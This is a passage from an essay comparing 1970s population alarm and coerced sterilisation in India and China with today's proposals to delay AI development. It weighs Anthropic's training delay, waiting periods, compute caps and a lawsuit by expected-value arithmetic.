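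Foreign alarm about population helped to pay for India's sterilisation campaign and made compulsion respectable. Ehrlich's book added to that alarm late, and Indian officials could plausibly say in his defence that they would have run the campaign without it. The Emergency probably mattered more than the foreign alarm or the book, because it removed the courts, newspapers and elections that could have stopped Sanjay Gandhi.

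### China's one-child policy

Western forecasts are better documented as an influence on China's one-child policy, but these were mostly the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth*. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that the key figure was Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European work of this kind on a trip in 1978. He and his colleagues then used the mathematics of missile guidance to project China's population a century ahead. They put the ideal population at about 700 million, when China already had nearly a billion people, and concluded that every couple would have to stop at one child. In Greenhalgh's account, their charts gave the leadership what looked like scientific proof.

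Other scholars, including the demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang, think the leaders had already made up their minds. Deng Xiaoping had set a target for income per person by 2000, which was easier to reach with fewer people, and officials had been pressing couples to have smaller families throughout the 1970s. On this view, Song did more to justify the policy than to bring it about. Ehrlich has only a small part in either account.

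China's campaign was larger than India's. By official counts, doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions in 1983 alone, many of them coerced. That year the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to the head of China's programme and Indira Gandhi. Fertility had been falling fast before the one-child policy began, so the policy can account for only part of the later decline.

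### Countries judged hopeless

The Paddock brothers proposed ending food aid to countries they judged beyond saving, and Ehrlich made a similar proposal in *New Scientist* in 1967. The United States never adopted the policy, which might have killed more people than the sterilisation campaigns did. During the drought, the United States sent India nine million tons of wheat, enough to feed about 45 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. If it had judged India hopeless and kept the wheat, many of those people could have starved within two years of a record harvest, and the decision would have helped to cause the famine that had been forecast.

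### Three morals

In his essay, Alexander compares Ehrlich with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Galton favoured voluntary methods, but his American followers forcibly sterilised between 60,000 and 150,000 people. Three invented characters in the essay argue about what lesson to draw from this comparison.

Adraste thinks some ideas lead so easily to atrocity that people should shun even their mild forms. Beroe replies that by this standard environmentalism would be more disreputable than eugenics, since far more people were sterilized in its name. Beroe would condemn the coercion and leave the ideas open to debate, because a society that bans an opinion loses the ability to correct its mistakes. Alexander agrees with Beroe on this last point.

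Coria, who appears only in the footnotes, argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong, because he sincerely expected a catastrophe, took his case to governments, and would have been right to recommend mass sterilisation if his forecast had been true. Alexander rejects this conclusion but admits that the problem bothers him.

Coria's defence fails even if we accept Ehrlich's forecast. A vasectomy in 1976 could have prevented starvation in the 1970s only by slightly reducing the number of small children who needed food. Ehrlich himself had written, in a line quoted by Pessimists Archive, that most of the people who would die "have already been born". Nor did India decide democratically, since the government imposed the sterilisation campaign after suspending civil liberties and lost power when it next held an election.

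Pessimists Archive draws a fourth moral, that alarm about AI would repeat the harm. A pause in AI training is nothing like forced surgery, but the essay raises a fair question about the harm a response can do. Even a sincere and correct warning can lead people to act in ways that do more harm than they prevent.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody takes the action, *f* the share of that risk the action removes, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of acting. The action is worthwhile when

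*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

The cost of acting should include any harm the action does, minus any good it does even if the alarm is false. Suppose somebody in 1968 gave Ehrlich's forecast only a 5 per cent chance of coming true and put the loss at 200 million deaths. These figures are illustrative, as are the others below, except for the number of operations and the deaths from them.

| | Crop research | Coerced sterilisation in India |
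|---|---|---|
| Chance of the famine (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of the risk removed (*f*) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Cost (*C*) | $1 billion | At least 4 million forced operations and about 1,800 deaths |
| Cost per death prevented | $1,000 | At least 400 forced operations |

A billion dollars is a high estimate of what the research cost, since the international crop institutes together spent only about $20 million a year in the early 1970s. Better varieties also made food cheaper whether or not a famine was coming, so they probably saved more money than they cost. Even people who dismissed Ehrlich's warnings had good reason to fund the research.

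The 0.1 per cent figure for sterilisation is a guess, but a much higher one would be hard to defend, because by 1980 the campaign could have reduced India's food needs by only a fraction of one per cent.

Coria's argument shows a weakness in the rule, which can seem to justify almost anything when a large enough loss is multiplied by a confident enough forecast. If Ehrlich had been certain of the famine, the expected deaths prevented would rise to 200,000, or one for every 20 forced operations, and some people would accept that trade. One remedy is to compare each action with the alternatives, since crop research and voluntary contraception did more good with a tiny fraction of the harm. Another is to rule out some acts, such as operating on people by force, whatever the result of the calculation. The second remedy matters most when the forecaster is overconfident, as Ehrlich was.

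### What AI's warners are asking for

Of the current proposals, safety research is the most like crop research. It costs money but forces nobody to give anything up, and some of it makes AI products more reliable whether or not a catastrophe is coming. It can also backfire. The method that taught chatbots to follow instructions came partly from safety researchers and helped start the commercial race.

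Dario Amodei used to be wary of slowing down. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained about people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he had changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the rule, he believes *f* used to be close to zero and no longer is.

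On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

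Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that the training delay will slow AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the forecasting model behind this figure gives slightly too low an estimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that would have gone into the new AI model still happens. Under the same forecasting model, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and a 60–90-day wait would delay it by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's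 model, so it does not independently confirm them.

These estimates measure only lost time. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. If the 100 staff improve either, the delay will have removed more risk than two or three days of lost time would alone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more critical of Amodei's September plan. He had compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the lower speed to 85. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a 15 per cent cap on the share of companies' computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that the cap would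 gain a year, and think even that is most likely not enough.

The most drastic request is now before a court in San Francisco, where Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and quote the companies' own leaders, such as Amodei, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that Florida had already asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

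### What would a delay have to achieve?

The main harm from delaying AI is losing the good it would have done in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year, so if advanced AI eventually prevented half of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean 31 million more deaths. If it also raised world output, now roughly $120 trillion, by a fifth, a year's delay would forgo $24 trillion, equivalent to another 24 million lives at $1 million per life.

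The total of 55 million is 0.66 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.66 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to the other proposals. The last two columns use the median estimates of existential catastrophe from the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, and treat such a catastrophe as the death of everyone alive.

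| Action | Delay to advanced AI | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | Share of the risk to remove if it is 20% | Share to remove if it is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of safety research | None | 0.001 | 0.006% | 1% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 2–3 days | 0.005 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 0.05 | 0.3% | 42% |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.19–0.28 | 1–1.4% | Impossible |
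| 15% cap on computing | 1 year | 0.66 | 3.3% | Impossible |
| A halt lasting ten years | 10 years | 6.6 | 33% | Impossible |

The worried group should support a year's delay if it removes as little as a thirtieth of the danger, while the sceptical group should oppose it even if it removes all of the danger. Both can be reasoning correctly, and they could still agree on safety research, which is worth $100 billion to the sceptics if it removes one hundredth of a risk they consider tiny.

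The assumed benefits are generous, which favours people who oppose delay. Anthropic's existing models remain on sale, so researchers can keep using them to look for drugs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that new technology takes decades to spread, clinical trials and hospitals will delay most cures longer than a pause of a few weeks at an AI company would. It is hard to argue both that AI will change the world too slowly to be dangerous and that a six-month pause would kill large numbers of people. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them will put the loss from extinction far higher and accept much longer delays.

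People who fear AI disagree most about how much risk a delay removes, which the table doesn't settle. Amodei's estimate of one in four is higher than the worried group's median, yet he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risk very small. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a court order that bound only five American companies would give about that much delay before Chinese companies took the lead, and might increase the danger after that. He also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

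Lifland accepts the point about China but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if the talks failed. So the disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is and whether China would agree to a deal, and the history of famine is little help in answering either question.

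A government unsure of these answers can still prepare. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Preparing requires little sacrifice, and a government can let a paused training run resume if the alarm turns out to be false, whereas few of the men sterilised in 1976 had any prospect of having the operation reversed.

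But India also shows that a government can misuse a programme set up by an earlier one. The targets, payments and sterilisation camps already existed when the Emergency began, and Sanjay Gandhi added force. Officials with the power to inspect data centres and block new models could also abuse it, for instance against a political opponent's company. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", and India's experience suggests that courts and voters need to be able to overturn such decisions.
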